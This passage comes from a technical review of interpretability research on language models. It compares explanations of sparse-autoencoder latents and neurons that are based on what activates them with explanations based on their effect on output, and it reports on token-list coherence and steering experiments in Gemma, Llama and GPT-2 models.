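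The reputation example is based on a real latent in layer 32 of Gemma-2 9B. Activating it makes the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The latent is active wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next. An explanation based on inputs would have to reproduce much of the model's reasoning about what comes next, whereas the effect on the output is obvious. More units may be like this as models become more capable.

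Arad and colleagues report that the intervention scores had a weak negative correlation with scores based on inputs. An explanation that accurately predicts when a unit fires is therefore not evidence that the unit's effect on the output is easy to explain.

### When a token list is enough

Arad and colleagues used only a latent's token list to score both what activates it and how it affects the output. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear among the top 20 in its vocabulary projection. For the output score, they amplified the latent after the words "In my experience," and checked how probable the best-ranked of those 20 tokens became. A latent whose list consists of forms of "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

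In the middle layers, both scores tended to be low, so a token list doesn't describe well what activates those latents or what they do to the output. The few latents that scored highly on both tended to promote words that go with the top token instead of the token itself. For example, one latent whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted a latent's list as coherent if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation of them, and if the latent's effect was concentrated on few tokens. About 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met these criteria. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents met them in the early layers, and over half did in the last layer. The exact shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples, but the pattern across layers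 was stable when they varied the cut-offs. When they matched latents to input tokens instead, many passed in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the model.

They then set latents to zero on the text that activated them most. Zeroing a latent with a coherent list changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For similar latents without such a list, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by more than two. A coherent list is good evidence that a latent has a real effect on the output, at least on text where the latent is very active.

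Other latents affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng identified such latents from their weights, and removing these latents changed the relevant attention far more than removing comparable ones did. A list of promoted tokens cannot describe this role. Plain neurons may also be harder to describe by their effects than latents are. Liu and Deng note that when Bills and colleagues tried explaining GPT-2 XL's neurons through next-token predictions, the results generally did not match their baseline.

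### Token lists and steering

Steering is a practical test of whether a researcher knows what a unit does to the output. Bhalla and colleagues reported in 2024 that methods based on vocabulary projection steered models towards simple concepts better than SAEs did. *AxBench* also found that SAE latents steer poorly, but Arad and colleagues made up part of the difference when they chose latents by output score.

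Their abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement over the scores published with *AxBench*, but their own run without the filter had already scored higher than those. Compared with that run, the filter nearly doubled the steering score in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by only about a fifth in layer 31, from 0.387 to 0.470. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the scores of other methods cover all 500 concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored 1.07 on both layers. SAEs are more competitive for steering than the 2024 comparison suggested, provided the concept has a suitable latent.

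A latent that affects the output can still be hard to steer with. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a method that keeps the 300 latents whose activity on the task's prompts most exceeds their activity on neutral ones, then drops those that barely change the next-token probabilities. In layer 20 of a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of latents needed a stronger push than any tested, compared with 46% in layer 36. Latents in late layers can be the hardest to steer with, even though their token lists are the clearest.

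### The evidence or the sentence

These experiments help explain why GPT-4's written explanations did so badly in the causal comparison. GPT-4 may have seen the wrong evidence, or a short sentence may not be enough to describe what matters about a neuron.

The evidence given to the explanation's writer clearly matters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept the writer and the form of the explanation the same, and the share of Llama neurons whose output the judge recognised rose from roughly 5% to 19% when the evidence came from projection. A sentence can therefore convey something about a neuron's effect if its writer is given evidence of that effect. It is less clear why the judge did not recognise the output of the other 81%. The token lists may have had no common theme, the sentences may have left out what the lists contained, or the judge may have made mistakes. Giving the judge the token list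 itself would show how much information is lost when the list is turned into a sentence. OpenAI made a similar comparison for firing, between lookup tables and explanations written from them, but there seems to be no equivalent for outputs.

The lack of output evidence cannot explain why the explanations did worse than the token-activation ranking, because the ranking also used only activations. The difference must come from something else, such as the ranking's access to the test prompts, the small number of excerpts GPT-4 saw, or the short phrase it had to write. The results of Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that the narrow choice of excerpts is an important part of the difference, since explanations based on top inputs did worst on moderate activations. But their own descriptions draw on dozens of channels, so some of the improvement may come from the longer text. The available experiments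 do not show how much of the difference comes from the evidence used and how much from the wording of the explanations.

Explanations of outputs might not have closed the gap either. The largest causal effects in GPT-2 XL were in the first layer, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that projection predicts outputs worst in early layers. Output evidence would be more likely to help in later layers, for example by finding neurons that promote the names of capitals. Researchers could test this by repeating the swaps with neurons ranked by token lists and by sentences written from those lists, first using the tokens that activate each neuron and then the tokens it promotes. Comparing each list with its sentence would measure how much is lost by using language, and comparing the two kinds of list would measure the effect of using different evidence.
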